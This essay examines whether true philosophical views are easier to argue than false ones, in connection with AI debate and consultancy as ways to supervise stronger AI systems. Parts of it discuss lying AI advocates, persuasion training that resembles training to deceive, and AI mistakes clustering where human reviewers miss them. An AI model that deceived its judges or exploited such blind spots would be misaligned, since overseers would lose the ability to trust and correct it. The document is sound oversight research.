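# Whether true philosophical positions are easier to argue persuasively than false ones

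## What it means for truth to be easier to argue

Presentism is the view that only present things exist, so Marie Curie once existed but no longer exists in any sense. Eternalism is the view that past, present and future things all exist, so Curie is as real as the Taj Mahal but located at an earlier time. At most one of these views is true. Suppose two equally able and well-prepared advocates argue for them in front of someone who has never thought about the matter. Does the advocate of the true view have the easier job? Some proposals for supervising advanced AI depend on the answer being yes.

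In the dispute about time, presentism has common sense behind it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presentism* (2018), more than a few of its opponents admit its intuitive appeal. One vivid argument for it is that a headache cannot exist without hurting, so last year's headache, which does not hurt, does not exist. A well-known objection to presentism comes from the theory of relativity. Observers who move relative to each other disagree about which distant events are happening now, and nothing in the physics picks out one of them as right. This objection takes longer to explain than the headache argument. Presentism is therefore probably easier to argue for than eternalism, so whether the truth has the advantage in this dispute depends on which view is true.

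The dispute belongs to metaphysics, the study of what exists and what it is like at the most general level. Like ethics, the study of what is good and what people ought to do, metaphysics lacks what AI researchers call ground truth, an answer that somebody knows independently of the argument and can use to check a verdict. Nobody can look up whether the past exists, or whether it is wrong to break a promise to save a stranger some trouble.

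This matters because AI systems may come to write philosophy that their readers cannot assess. Such readers have little to judge by except how convincing the writing is, and may take persuasiveness as a sign of competence. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan in which human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, developers use the grades to make better systems, those systems grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Plenty of readers can tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was very good without being able to write like him, but they also had the help of his critics, which a grader alone with one fluent system would lack. Forethought, the research organization that published the essay, has since discussed on a podcast whether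 people could tell that an AI had become superhuman at philosophy.

### How debate and consultancy work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Each can attack what the other has said. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each system to win as often as it can.

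"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AI systems debating before a human judge where the judge should go on vacation. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali, which is warmer. The first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of passports, or list every consideration for and against both places, because each system has a reason to look for flaws in the other's answer.

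The case for AI debate depends on Irving and colleagues' premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They wrote that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. They granted that someone could accept it for telling cats from dogs in photographs but doubt it for complex moral questions, where people may not let go of a mistaken first sentiment. They also required the two debating systems to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. They admitted that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive, and they rely on the opponent, which gains by exposing deception, to protect against this.

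In the original proposal, the two systems choose their answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had two advocates read a short story that the judge never saw. The judge got a question about the story with two possible answers, one of them correct, and began by stating a probability for each. A random draw decided which advocate would defend which answer. Each advocate wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, then the judge and the advocates took turns until the judge chose to stop. The judge's score depended on his or her final probability for the correct answer, with a small deduction for every extra round. The advocates could quote short passages from the story, and the software marked these as genuine, so the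 judge could rely on them as evidence without trusting either advocate.

Consultancy is the same arrangement without the opponent. One advocate, the consultant, is randomly assigned the right or the wrong answer with equal probability and argues for it, while the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues doubled the length of the consultant's turns so that the judge would have as much to read per round as in a debate. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which people rate a single AI system's answers and the system learns to give answers that people rate highly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy. Most people who ask an AI about free will or abortion are in that position too, except that no experimenter will tell them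 afterwards whether the AI's answer was right.

### Three meanings of "easier to argue"

The truth advantage is how much more persuasive an advocate for the true side is than an equally skilled advocate for the false side. This can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse.

The most familiar is a head-to-head advantage. Let W be the share of debates in which the judge picks the true side when the two advocates are equally skilled. The claim is:

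W > 1/2

A high W can also reflect what judges believed before the debate. If 70 judges in 100 already believed the true answer, the debate may have contributed nothing to a W of 0.7. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore asked judges for their opinions beforehand. Comparing the judges' verdicts with those opinions shows the effect of the arguments.

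A lone-advocate advantage concerns belief shift, the change in a listener's stated belief from before an argument to after it. Say the judge starts with credence b in the true thesis, where credence is just confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. After listening only to an advocate of the truth, the judge's credence in the true thesis is t. After listening only to an advocate of the falsehood, it is f. The claim is that the truth's advocate moves the judge further:

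t − b > b − f

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) uses a related measure called the agent score difference. It is the log of the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing an AI argue for it, minus the log of the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing an AI argue for that one. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not sum to 1. If the judge believes the truthful AI with probability 0.8 and the lying AI with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive difference means that an AI that wants the judge to agree with it does better by telling the truth.

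But a positive score difference does not show that argument favors the truth. Keep the 0.8 and the 0.6, and suppose that the judge gave the true answer a probability of 0.7 at the start. The truthful AI then added 0.1, while the lying AI raised the false answer from 0.3 to 0.6. The score still comes out at 0.29 in favor of truth, though the falsehood gained three times as much from being argued. (The comparison of shifts has its own weakness here, since a judge who already leans toward the truth has less room to move that way. Judges who start near 0.5 are the cleanest test of both.)

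Then there is a growing advantage. Write A(s) for the truth advantage, on whichever measure, when the advocates have skill s. The claim is:

A(s₂) > A(s₁) whenever s₂ > s₁

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest testing whether the score difference between true and false positions is larger for more skilled AI models, measuring a model's skill by its average score across the sides it argues. This is arguably the claim that matters most for supervision, because the systems people will need to supervise may argue better than any that researchers have tested. Sudhir and colleagues say that a rising trend among today's models would be encouraging but would not guarantee that the trend continues.

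In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) call a debate truth-promoting if the winning answer does not deviate from the truth whenever both sides play optimally. They expect the most convincing answer to be the most accurate one in a debate about the solution to a system of equations. They do not expect this in general in a debate about which of two immigration policies does more social good, because a compelling lie may beat the correct answer.

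The three claims can come apart, as the invented figures below show. In every case the judges start out undecided, at 50%.

| Invented case | True side wins, ordinary advocates | Lone advocate's shift toward truth | Lone advocate's shift toward falsehood | True side wins, expert advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw | 70% | 20 points | 20 points | 80% |
| Awkward objection | 40% | 25 points | 10 points | 48% |
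| Blundering novices | 70% | 25 points | 10 points | 55% |

In the hidden-flaw case, the false view sounds plausible until an opponent names the flaw. A consultant argues without an opponent and won't point out the flaw, so consultants do as well arguing for the false view as for the true one. In the awkward-objection case, the true view is attractive when nobody attacks it, but one objection takes two minutes to state and twenty to answer. Experts answer it faster than novices, so the true side does better as skill increases, but it still loses more debates than it wins. In the last case, novices on the false side undermine their own argument, which experts avoid doing. The true side stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 20 points above an even split with novices to 5 with experts. This raises the question of whether it would stay ahead with even more skilled advocates.

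This arithmetic requires knowing which side is true. Suppose that presentists beat equally skilled eternalists before 60 of 100 undecided judges. W is 0.6 if presentism is true and 0.4 if eternalism is true, so the same verdicts could show an advantage for truth or for falsehood, and adding more judges would not settle which. Debate experiments therefore mostly use questions with known answers, such as facts about a story, and applying their results to philosophy takes a further argument. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training AI models through debate, warns that where no objective truth anchors the discussion, an AI judge may find it much harder than in mathematics to tell sound reasoning from plausible or flattering arguments. Ethics adds another difficulty, because philosophers disagree about whether moral claims have any truth beyond what people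 would accept on reflection.

### Bad arguments for true views, and sincere arguments for false ones

An argument is persuasive if it raises the listener's confidence in its conclusion. It is good if its premises are credible and support the conclusion. A persuasive argument can still be bad. For example, the presentist slogan "Only present things exist" can mean that only present things exist now, which nobody denies; an eternalist will agree that Curie does not exist now. An advocate could get a listener to accept this trivial reading and then continue as if the listener had agreed that Curie is not part of reality at all. This might work well, but it would be a bad argument even if presentism were true, and in that case its success would still add to the measured truth advantage. So a truth advantage does not have to come from the true side having better arguments. It can come from a judge's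 prior sympathies or a catchy slogan.

The 2018 premise also doesn't carry over directly to philosophy, because it is about lies and most false philosophical claims are not lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the most widely accepted definition, on which a person lies by telling somebody something that the speaker believes to be false, intending the other person to believe it. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the man is somewhere else, but the man is in fact there, so the prisoner has lied even though his statement is true. Someone who sincerely reports that an enemy has weapons it does not have has said something false without lying.

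Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to debate in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. In experiments where the correct answer is known, the "liar" is whichever advocate has to defend the wrong answer. They argue that an advocate that sincerely believed the wrong answer could defend it as effectively as its opponent defends the right one, which would cast doubt on the premise behind debate.

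That may concede too much, since a sincere mistake can still run into contrary evidence. But it does separate the burden of hiding the truth from the burden of defending something false. A liar knows the truth and has to hide it without contradicting the story told so far, whereas a philosopher who believes a false theory has nothing to hide and may have spent thirty years making it consistent. Philosophy therefore needs a stronger premise, that defending a falsehood is harder than refuting one even when the defender believes it. That is possible only if false theories tend to have defects that an opponent can find and a judge can recognize, such as a contradiction or a consequence that almost nobody would accept.

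## The view that truth has the advantage, in philosophy too

The idea that false theories have defects an opponent can find and a judge can recognize is very old, although its first defenders were thinking more about lawsuits and religion than metaphysics. In *Rhetoric*, his treatise on persuasive speaking, Aristotle held that true and just things naturally tend to win against their opposites and are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in." When judges reached the wrong verdict, he blamed the speakers on the right side for arguing badly.

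Taken loosely, Aristotle's view that truth has the advantage could never turn out wrong, because one can blame any defeat of the truth on a bad speaker. If the speakers are equally skilled, it becomes the head-to-head claim that the true side wins more than half the time. Aristotle also thought the judge's state of mind mattered. He compared stirring a judge to anger, envy or pity to warping a carpenter's rule before using it, and he approved of courts that forbade irrelevant speeches. He granted that instruction doesn't work on some audiences, and that a speaker facing them has to argue from notions everybody already shares.

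Milton wrote *Areopagitica* to argue against censorship. Solomon recounts in *History Speaks* that Milton appealed to Parliament in 1644 to reconsider the law it had passed a year earlier for licensing the press. Milton asked who had ever known Truth to lose "in a free and open encounter." He thought stratagems and licensing work in error's favor, so removing them can only help the truth. His confidence was partly religious, since he held that Truth is strong "next to the Almighty," and a reader who doesn't share his faith will want another reason to believe that truth has the advantage.

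John Stuart Mill gave a cautious version of this view in *On Liberty* (1859). He counted the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution among the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces. The Reformation, he wrote, broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and each time the authorities put it down. He held that people are often as zealous for error as for truth, and that enough punishment will usually stop the spread of either. He thought the real advantage of a true opinion is that somebody will generally rediscover it, until one rediscovery falls in a tolerant period and gathers enough support to survive. Because errors come back too, Mill also needs his other claim, that wrong opinions gradually give way once people hear the facts and arguments against them.

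The gradual process Mill described takes much longer than a six-round debate, but he also made a point that bears directly on debate. He wrote that in mathematics all the argument is on one side, while in morals, religion and politics, three-fourths of the case for any disputed opinion consists in dispelling the appearances that favor some other opinion. If he was right, false moral views should do better in consultancy than in debate, where an opponent can dispel the appearances in their favor.

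### Why one conflict can be enough

The modern version of this view rests on a point of logic that applies to philosophical claims as much as to any others. Truths never contradict one another, but a false thesis must conflict with some truth. Suppose an opponent tries to refute a thesis T by finding further claims, A, which together with T entail a consequence C, and then convincing the judge that C is false. If T is false, the opponent may be able to do this using only truths. If T is true, then either A contains a falsehood or C is true, so the opponent has to convince the judge of at least one falsehood.

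The same reasoning shows why a single conflict can outweigh a great deal of other argument. T can be true only if C is true or something in A is false. A judge with consistent credences must therefore satisfy:

P(T) ≤ P(C) + P(A contains a falsehood)

If the judge gives C a probability of 2% and thinks there is a 5% chance of a mistake in A, the judge can't consistently give T more than 7%. The advocate of T may have ten other excellent arguments, but they won't help unless they change the judge's mind about A or C.

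Irving and colleagues proposed a form of AI debate in which exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving an opponent's point unanswered. The researchers worried that human judges would find this unnatural, and might still believe an emotionally convincing point after a weaker one from the same speaker proved misleading.

Irving and colleagues also described how one lie leads to another. In a game they played informally, two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each player may reveal one pixel. The honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit that it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that there should then also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the liar has to invent another explanation.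 The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but did not test this formally.

They did run an experiment with handwritten digits. Two programs took turns revealing pixels, six in all, to an image classifier that saw nothing else of the picture. When the lying program had to name its false digit in advance, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. When the liar could win with any wrong digit the classifier settled on, the honest program won only 74.4%. Part of the gap arises because naming the digit left the honest program with one rival digit to beat instead of nine. Still, the one-conflict mechanism works best against a fixed thesis, and someone arguing against a philosopher who changes a thesis a little with every objection is in much the same position as the honest program facing nine rivals.

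### The verification principle applied to itself

Logical positivism, a movement that flourished between the world wars, stated its claims clearly enough for people to attack them. *Verifiability Principle* gives its most distinctive doctrine, that a sentence is cognitively meaningful (capable of being true or false) only if it is analytic or empirically verifiable. An analytic sentence is one whose truth or falsity depends only on what its words mean, such as "No bachelor is married." "The sun is 93 million miles from the earth" is empirically verifiable because astronomers can measure the distance. "The past is as real as the present" appears to be neither analytic nor verifiable. If so, it is neither true nor false, and presentists and eternalists have no real disagreement about it.

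The refutation goes like this:

1. Positivists put the principle forward as something true.
2. By the principle, it must then be either analytic or empirically verifiable.
3. No observation could verify it. One could observe how people use the word "meaningful," but people argue about God and time as if there were something to be right about, which if anything counts against the principle.
4. It does not seem to be analytic either. Someone who denies it may be mistaken, but has not contradicted himself in the way that someone who speaks of a married bachelor has.
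5. So the principle fails its own test, and cannot be true.

A judge needs very little expertise to follow this argument, and the positivist supplies its most important premise. Weinberg made a broader version of the objection in *Elimination of Metaphysics*. Positivists objected to metaphysical claims because no empirical method could settle them, and he pointed out that no empirical method could settle many of the positivists' own doctrines either.

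A positivist can reply that the principle is a recommendation about how to use the word "meaningful," and so is neither true nor false. That avoids the contradiction, but a metaphysician can decline the recommendation, and the principle no longer shows that metaphysics is nonsense. The positivist can instead say that the principle belongs to a separate level of language, used for talking about the sentences of science, and does not apply to itself. The metaphysician will then ask for the same exemption. Some philosophers still think a careful version of this second reply succeeds, so the refutation is less final than its reputation suggests.

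It is also uncertain whether refutation ended positivism. In *Verification*, Pelletier and Linsky study a different objection, that nobody can work out what would verify a string of words without first knowing what it means. They think the positivists, especially Rudolf Carnap, never answered it, and they suggest it dropped out of the discussion for sociological reasons. If a good objection can disappear for such reasons, a theory can too, so the fall of positivism is weaker evidence for the power of argument than it looks.

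### Ten people in torment and ten more

The second example comes from ethics. On the average view of population ethics, often called average utilitarianism, one outcome is better than another if and only if its average well-being is higher. Imagine a world of ten people whose lives are torment, each with a welfare of −100. Now add ten more people at −90, without changing anything for the first ten:

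(10 × −100 + 10 × −90) / 20 = −95

The average has risen from −100 to −95, so on the average view the world has improved. But nobody is better off, twice as many people are in torment, and the total has fallen from −1,000 to −1,900.

Anyone can check the arithmetic, so the judge only has to supply the moral verdict that this is no improvement. *Population Ethics* has a more extreme version, in which a million people join a single sufferer and their agony is very slightly milder than his. It reports that the average view has very little support among moral philosophers. Grill (2023), who is trying to rescue the view in *The Sum of Averages*, agrees that almost no one accepts it.

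His attempt is a good test of the claim that each defense opens a new point of attack. A standard objection to the average view is that it averages over everyone who ever lives, so whether it is good to have a child today depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Grill instead averages the lifetime well-being of the people born in each period, such as a year, and then adds up the averages. The Egyptians then have no bearing on whether a birth today is good. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) replied with a case involving three people. In outcome B, each is slightly worse off than in outcome A, and one is born later.

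| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 11, born in period 2 | 10, born in period 2 |
| Second person | 21, born in period 1 | 20, born in period 2 |
| Third person | 31, born in period 1 | 30, born in period 1 |
| Average for period 1 | 26 | 30 |
| Average for period 2 | 11 | 15 |
| Sum of averages | 37 | 45 |

Moving the second person raises both averages, so Grill's view ranks B above A even though everyone is worse off. The repair introduced this problem, which the original average view does not have.

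Not every defense weakens a theory so much. Another old objection is that the average view favors the early death of anyone whose life is going worse than average. Grill answers it by counting well-being over whole lives. An early death usually makes a life worse as a whole, so it lowers the average. This answer seems to work, and it weakens the theory very little. New defenses tend to create new weaknesses, but they don't always, and a clever enough defender of a false theory might get lucky several times in a row.

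A worse difficulty is that the average view's rivals also have unwelcome consequences. On the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of people whose lives are wonderful. According to *Population Ethics*, several theorems prove that no theory of population can satisfy every principle that people find intuitively desirable. So the true theory, if there is one, also conflicts with something that seems right, and a judge who rejected every theory with an unwelcome consequence would reject the true one too. The judge has to decide which consequences are really false, and a theory's defender may accept some of them.

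### Knowing things that nobody can verify

The essay by Bentham's Bulldog gives examples of things people know but can't verify. Stars that have receded beyond the visible universe still exist, and the universe did not begin five minutes ago with the appearance of great age. Other examples are that logical positivism is false and that average utilitarianism is not the right moral view, which philosophers had to work to find out. Natural selection never favored being right about such things. It favored intelligence because intelligence helped people reproduce, and some ability at philosophy came with it. AI developers can aim at that ability directly, so in the long run AI systems should be better at philosophy than people are.

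One might object that people have insight into morality only because moral truth depends on what they would value after reflection. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this can't explain how people know whether God exists or which theory of time is right, since neither depends on anyone's attitudes.

The essay is about whether AI could discover philosophical truths, not whether those truths are easier to argue for. But if people know some truths that they can't verify, judges can use them to refute false theories. And if people can recognize better philosophy than they can write, judges may be able to follow advocates more capable than themselves.

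Some of its examples are more useful than others. The five-minute universe helps little, because hardly anyone needed an argument to give it up. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about what probability someone should give to a coin toss after waking from a sleep that may have erased her memory, but concedes that readers may want to substitute their own example. Positivism is the most useful example, because serious philosophers believed it and their successors do not. But the grounds for thinking positivism false are the same arguments that persuaded people to abandon it, so its defeat doesn't independently show that the right arguments persuade people. The winners of a philosophical dispute will always say that the truth won, whether or not it did. Mill observed that every age has held opinions that later ages found false and even absurd.

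The claim about recognition has a similar problem. Irving and colleagues point out that an amateur can watch two professionals play Go and estimate which is better without being able to evaluate their moves. But the amateur can count the score at the end, and philosophy has no score. A reader may see that Parfit and one of his critics are both excellent and still have no idea which of them is right.

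Bentham's Bulldog admits as much, suggesting that the ideal follower of Kant, who puts duty first, may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, who puts welfare first. Bentham's Bulldog answers that philosophy can't be formal skill alone, because people know things that can be denied without contradiction. This is a good reply, but it shows only that people have knowledge that consistency alone would not give them. It doesn't show that a grader can detect such knowledge in the quality of someone's reasoning.

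Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at "maybe 60%" that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks that even if such systems fell short, they would likely come closer than people do. Bentham's Bulldog is less sure that philosophical ability would arrive automatically with superintelligence. Better reasoning may only make beliefs more coherent, so a system that began with the wrong intuitions would end up consistent but wrong. At some level, AI might also stop being better at recognizing good philosophy than at doing it, and a plan in which each generation of AI grades the next would then fail. The 60% covers only finding the answers, so the odds that AI finds them and a judge can also identify them from the arguments cannot be higher.

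### What the judge has to get right

In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates refuted people by having them state a view, getting them to agree to a few further claims, and showing that the view and the claims could not all be true. Davidson points out in *Plato's Philosopher* that this reveals only an inconsistency. The other person may resolve it by giving up a true belief, and so may lose knowledge as easily as gain it.

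According to *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*, the classical scholar Gregory Vlastos concluded that Socrates must have assumed that anyone with a false moral belief also holds true beliefs that entail its negation. Socrates would need this assumption to get from consistency to truth. It is doubtful that he made it. *Socratic philosophizing* (2020) reports that other scholars rejected parts of Vlastos's reading, and that Vlastos himself came to think his account of the method fitted only one dialogue, the *Gorgias*. But for truth to have the advantage in a debate about ethics, the judge would need to be something like the person Vlastos described, and would also have to keep the true beliefs and give up the false one.

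A rough model shows how much truth's advantage depends on judges accepting true premises more often than false ones. Suppose that a judge accepts each true premise with probability 0.8 and each false one with probability 0.3, independently, and that a refutation takes three premises, including the claim that the thesis's consequence is false. If the thesis is false, all three premises can be true, and the refutation succeeds with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. If the thesis is true, at least one premise must be false, so the refutation succeeds with probability at most 0.8² × 0.3, or about 0.19. If skilled advocates can make false premises as acceptable as true ones, the 0.3 rises to 0.8 and truth no longer has an advantage.

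Irving and colleagues thought that above some threshold of judging ability, what debate can achieve is limited almost entirely by the debaters' ability. They did not know whether people meet that threshold. They were particularly concerned about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They suggested that it might be enough to know which questions people cannot judge well.

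Refutation can rule out some philosophical theses even when no one already knows the right answer. A thesis that fails its own test is a very clear example. But in ethics, refutation can rule out a false theory only if the judge sees that the theory's consequences are false. Aristotle, who trusted people's instinct for the truth, believed that some human beings are slaves by nature. If an opponent had shown him that his ethics permitted slavery, he would not have taken it as an objection.

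## The view that truth wins only where claims can be checked

A teacher can show a pupil that he forgot to carry the one by asking him to do the sum again, but nobody could have corrected Aristotle about slavery that way. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin, who studied how groups solve problems, arranged tasks along a line between cases like these. At one end are intellective tasks, such as sums and logic puzzles, where somebody who has the right answer can demonstrate it to people who don't. At the other end are judgmental tasks, such as choosing the better of two paintings, where nobody can demonstrate that an answer is right.

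How easily an answer can be checked affects who wins the argument. One member of a group of five who has the right answer to a sum will usually persuade the other four, but may need a supporter on harder problems. On matters of judgment, groups tend to go with the majority, so one person with good taste in paintings will usually lose to four with bad taste. Niccum (2022), in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, describes a later study that also found demonstrability may be key to how one person convinces a group of the correct solution. Nate Meikle, a business professor at the University of Kansas, said that group members find it hard to work out whom to listen to, and may care more about pleasing the boss than about being right.

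If metaphysics and ethics are judgmental, the truth may have no advantage in a debate about them. The verdict will mostly depend on what the judges already believed and on which advocate argued better.

### Presentism and the four conditions

In 1986 Laughlin and his co-author Alan Ellis listed what it takes for one member of a group to demonstrate an answer to the others:

1. The group agrees on a conceptual system, such as arithmetic, in which the problem has a solution.
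2. The group has enough information to reach the solution within that system.
3. Members who can't solve the problem themselves know enough to recognize a correct solution when they see one.
4. The member with the correct solution has the ability, motivation and time to show it to the others.

Mathematics meets these conditions so well that AI-written proofs now often come with code that lets a computer check every step. Presentism, the view that only present things exist, meets them far less well.

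Presentists and eternalists accept the same logic and physics but disagree about what the physics implies. Eternalists take relativity as strong evidence that there is no single worldwide present. Presentists can answer that there is one but that physics can't detect it. No experiment could show whether that answer is reasonable, so the two sides share a conceptual system for only part of the question.

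More information would probably not help. A world where Marie Curie no longer exists in any sense contains the same photographs, notebooks and memories of her as a world where she exists at an earlier time. It is hard to think of an observation that would differ between the two.

A judge can recognize some mistakes, such as a shift from one meaning of "exists" to another. But philosophers who have studied the nature of time for decades know all the standard arguments and still disagree, so a newcomer is unlikely to recognize the full solution when somebody presents it.

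Better advocates would clearly help with the last condition, since an AI system doesn't get bored and could answer a judge's questions for weeks. But they could also make it harder for the judge to recognize a correct solution. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems may solve problems in AI safety with arguments that people cannot evaluate. It also argues that optimization pressure on these systems concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Readers can check even less in philosophy than in AI safety research.

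Laughlin thought some tasks, such as guessing a rule from examples, were only partly intellective. If the examples are 2, 4 and 8, anyone can demonstrate that the rule is not "odd numbers," but nobody can demonstrate that it is "keep doubling" rather than "even numbers." *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with sets of four people working alone on problems of this type. The groups did about as well as the second-best of the four individuals at finding correct hypotheses, and as well as the best at rejecting implausible ones. If philosophy works like this, judges should be better at rejecting false theories than at picking the true one from those that remain.

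### Van Inwagen's ideal debate

In his 2006 book *The Problem of Evil*, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen was pessimistic that philosophical truths would win even if the judges were cleverer and had more time. His standard for a successful argument involves the same roles as an AI debate.

Hu's *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* describes van Inwagen's criterion for a successful argument. By this criterion, an argument for a claim succeeds if someone could use it, under ideal circumstances, to convert ideal agnostics to belief in the claim while an ideal opponent argues back. Everyone present has the highest possible intelligence and logical skill, is intellectually honest, and has unlimited time and patience. The agnostics want to know the truth and have no initial leaning either way.

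Ideal agnostics share the common beliefs of their time and culture, some of which may be false. A successful argument can therefore have a false conclusion. Van Inwagen notes that an argument for the infinity of space might have convinced ideal agnostics in the eighteenth century but might not convince an audience today.

*Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure* (Fischer and Tognazzini 2007) describes two stricter standards that van Inwagen rejected. The first requires a knockdown argument from premises that nobody could dispute. The second requires an argument that would convert a determined opponent, which van Inwagen doubted any philosophical argument could do, however rational the opponent was.

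He thought that no argument for a substantive philosophical thesis meets his own standard either. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Philosophers have debated the well-known arguments for a long time, in conditions close enough to those of an ideal debate.
2. If one of these arguments could convert ideal agnostics, its conclusion would probably have wider support among philosophers than any substantive thesis actually has.
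3. So probably none of them could.

This covers only arguments that philosophers already know. An AI system might find a new one, and the failure of the old ones would be weak evidence that the new one would fail too.

The disagreement he had in mind shows up in the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which Hanna (2014) cites in *Philosophical success*. Of the faculty it targeted, 72.8% accepted or leaned toward atheism, but among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 72.3% accepted or leaned toward theism. The specialists may know better arguments, or, as Hanna suggests, theists may be more likely to take up the subject.

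On free will, 34.8% of respondents accepted compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do, and another 24.3% leaned toward it. Only 13.7% accepted or leaned toward libertarianism, the view that people have free will but wouldn't if earlier causes determined everything they do, and 12.3% accepted or leaned toward the view that nobody has free will. The 2020 survey polled a broader group and found about 59% for compatibilism, 19% for libertarianism and 11% for no free will. David Chalmers, who ran both surveys with David Bourget, argued in 2015 that philosophers have not converged on the truth about the big questions the way scientists have in the hard sciences.

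### Is the standard too high?

Kelly and McGrath (2017), in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, reject both van Inwagen's standard and his inference from disagreement. Hu reconstructs their objection to the standard as follows. If an obviously valid argument for an interesting philosophical conclusion had only premises that were common knowledge, ideal agnostics would know the premises and be clever enough to have drawn the conclusion already, so there would be no agnostics left to convert. The argument could not succeed by van Inwagen's standard, even though nobody could ask for a better one.

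Hu answers that someone can know two things without putting them together. A person may know that flowers are the reproductive structures of plants, and that people send flowers to graves, without ever thinking that people send the reproductive structures of plants to graves. An argument can succeed by pointing out the connection. Kelly and McGrath could reply that agnostics with unlimited patience would have already worked through every combination of things they know. Hu therefore gives them unlimited patience only once the debate begins. This looks a little contrived, but it keeps the main point of the standard, and Hu is surely right that people often fail to connect what they know. An advocate who connects two of the judge's beliefs also gives the judge something to check without an answer key.

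The inference from disagreement seems weaker. William Hasker, reviewing van Inwagen's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that philosophers and their graduate students are not neutral, so their debates may be a poor guide to what neutral judges would decide. Someone who defended libertarianism in a dissertation and has taught it ever since is more like an advocate than a neutral judge.

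Hanna objects that van Inwagen never says how much evidence the audience would require, though he often compares the audience to a criminal jury, which has to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. Hanna proposes that an argument succeeds if enough of the ideal audience would conclude that it meets the weakest standard of evidence sufficient for knowledge. Hanna thinks this might mean showing that the conclusion is more likely true than not, or perhaps substantially more likely. Hanna requires only "enough" of the audience because ideal agnostics might have different intuitions, and those differences could remain after any amount of honest reasoning. On this standard, an argument that convinces 70% of philosophers may well succeed.

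Hanna also notes that van Inwagen's conclusion looks like a substantive philosophical thesis. If it is true, no argument for it succeeds, including van Inwagen's. This problem resembles the one facing the verification principle but is less serious, because a claim can be true even if no argument for it would convert an ideal audience. Van Inwagen could accept that his argument fails by his own standard and still think its conclusion is correct, though he couldn't expect ideal agnostics to agree with him.

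Alexander argues in *Three Consequences of van Inwagen's Account of Philosophical Success* that the account would leave agnostics undecided forever. Most people have no opinion on a philosophical question before they hear the arguments. If ideal agnostics would stay undecided after hearing them all, and people should try to be ideally rational, then nobody should ever have made up their mind. Alexander also asks how the ideal advocates came to have opinions. Van Inwagen imagines Norma, who thinks that there are no abstract objects such as numbers, debating Ronald, who thinks that there are. If Norma's best arguments shouldn't convince the audience, it is unclear why they should convince Norma. Alexander concludes that she must have some reason for her view that is not an argument.

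Alexander's third complaint is that defeating an argument becomes too easy, because an opponent needs only to tell a story that is true for all anyone knows. A theist could defeat an argument that God does not exist just by mentioning the ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence from the concept of God. Since the ontological argument might be sound for all anyone knows, the debate would end immediately.

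These objections matter for AI debate because the judge there usually has to choose a side. In van Inwagen's debate, the opponent wins if the audience's verdict is "not proven." Suppose agnostics are 50% confident in a true thesis before the debate and 60% confident after hearing both sides. Van Inwagen would count the argument a failure because they still don't believe the thesis, but if they had to pick a side, they would all pick the right one. Fischer and Tognazzini suggest counting an argument as successful, at least to a degree, if it makes neutral agnostics somewhat more inclined to accept its conclusion. So van Inwagen may be right about belief even if the true side has an advantage when judges must choose. But real judges get tired and like some speakers better than others, which could easily erase a ten-point advantage.

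### Accepting the consequence

A philosopher can always defend a theory by accepting its unwelcome consequences. The total view of population ethics, for example, ranks 200 billion people whose welfare is 1 above one billion people whose welfare is 100, because their total welfare is twice as high. Most people find this very hard to believe. But a defender can say that nobody can picture 200 billion people, so the feeling that the smaller population is better deserves little trust.

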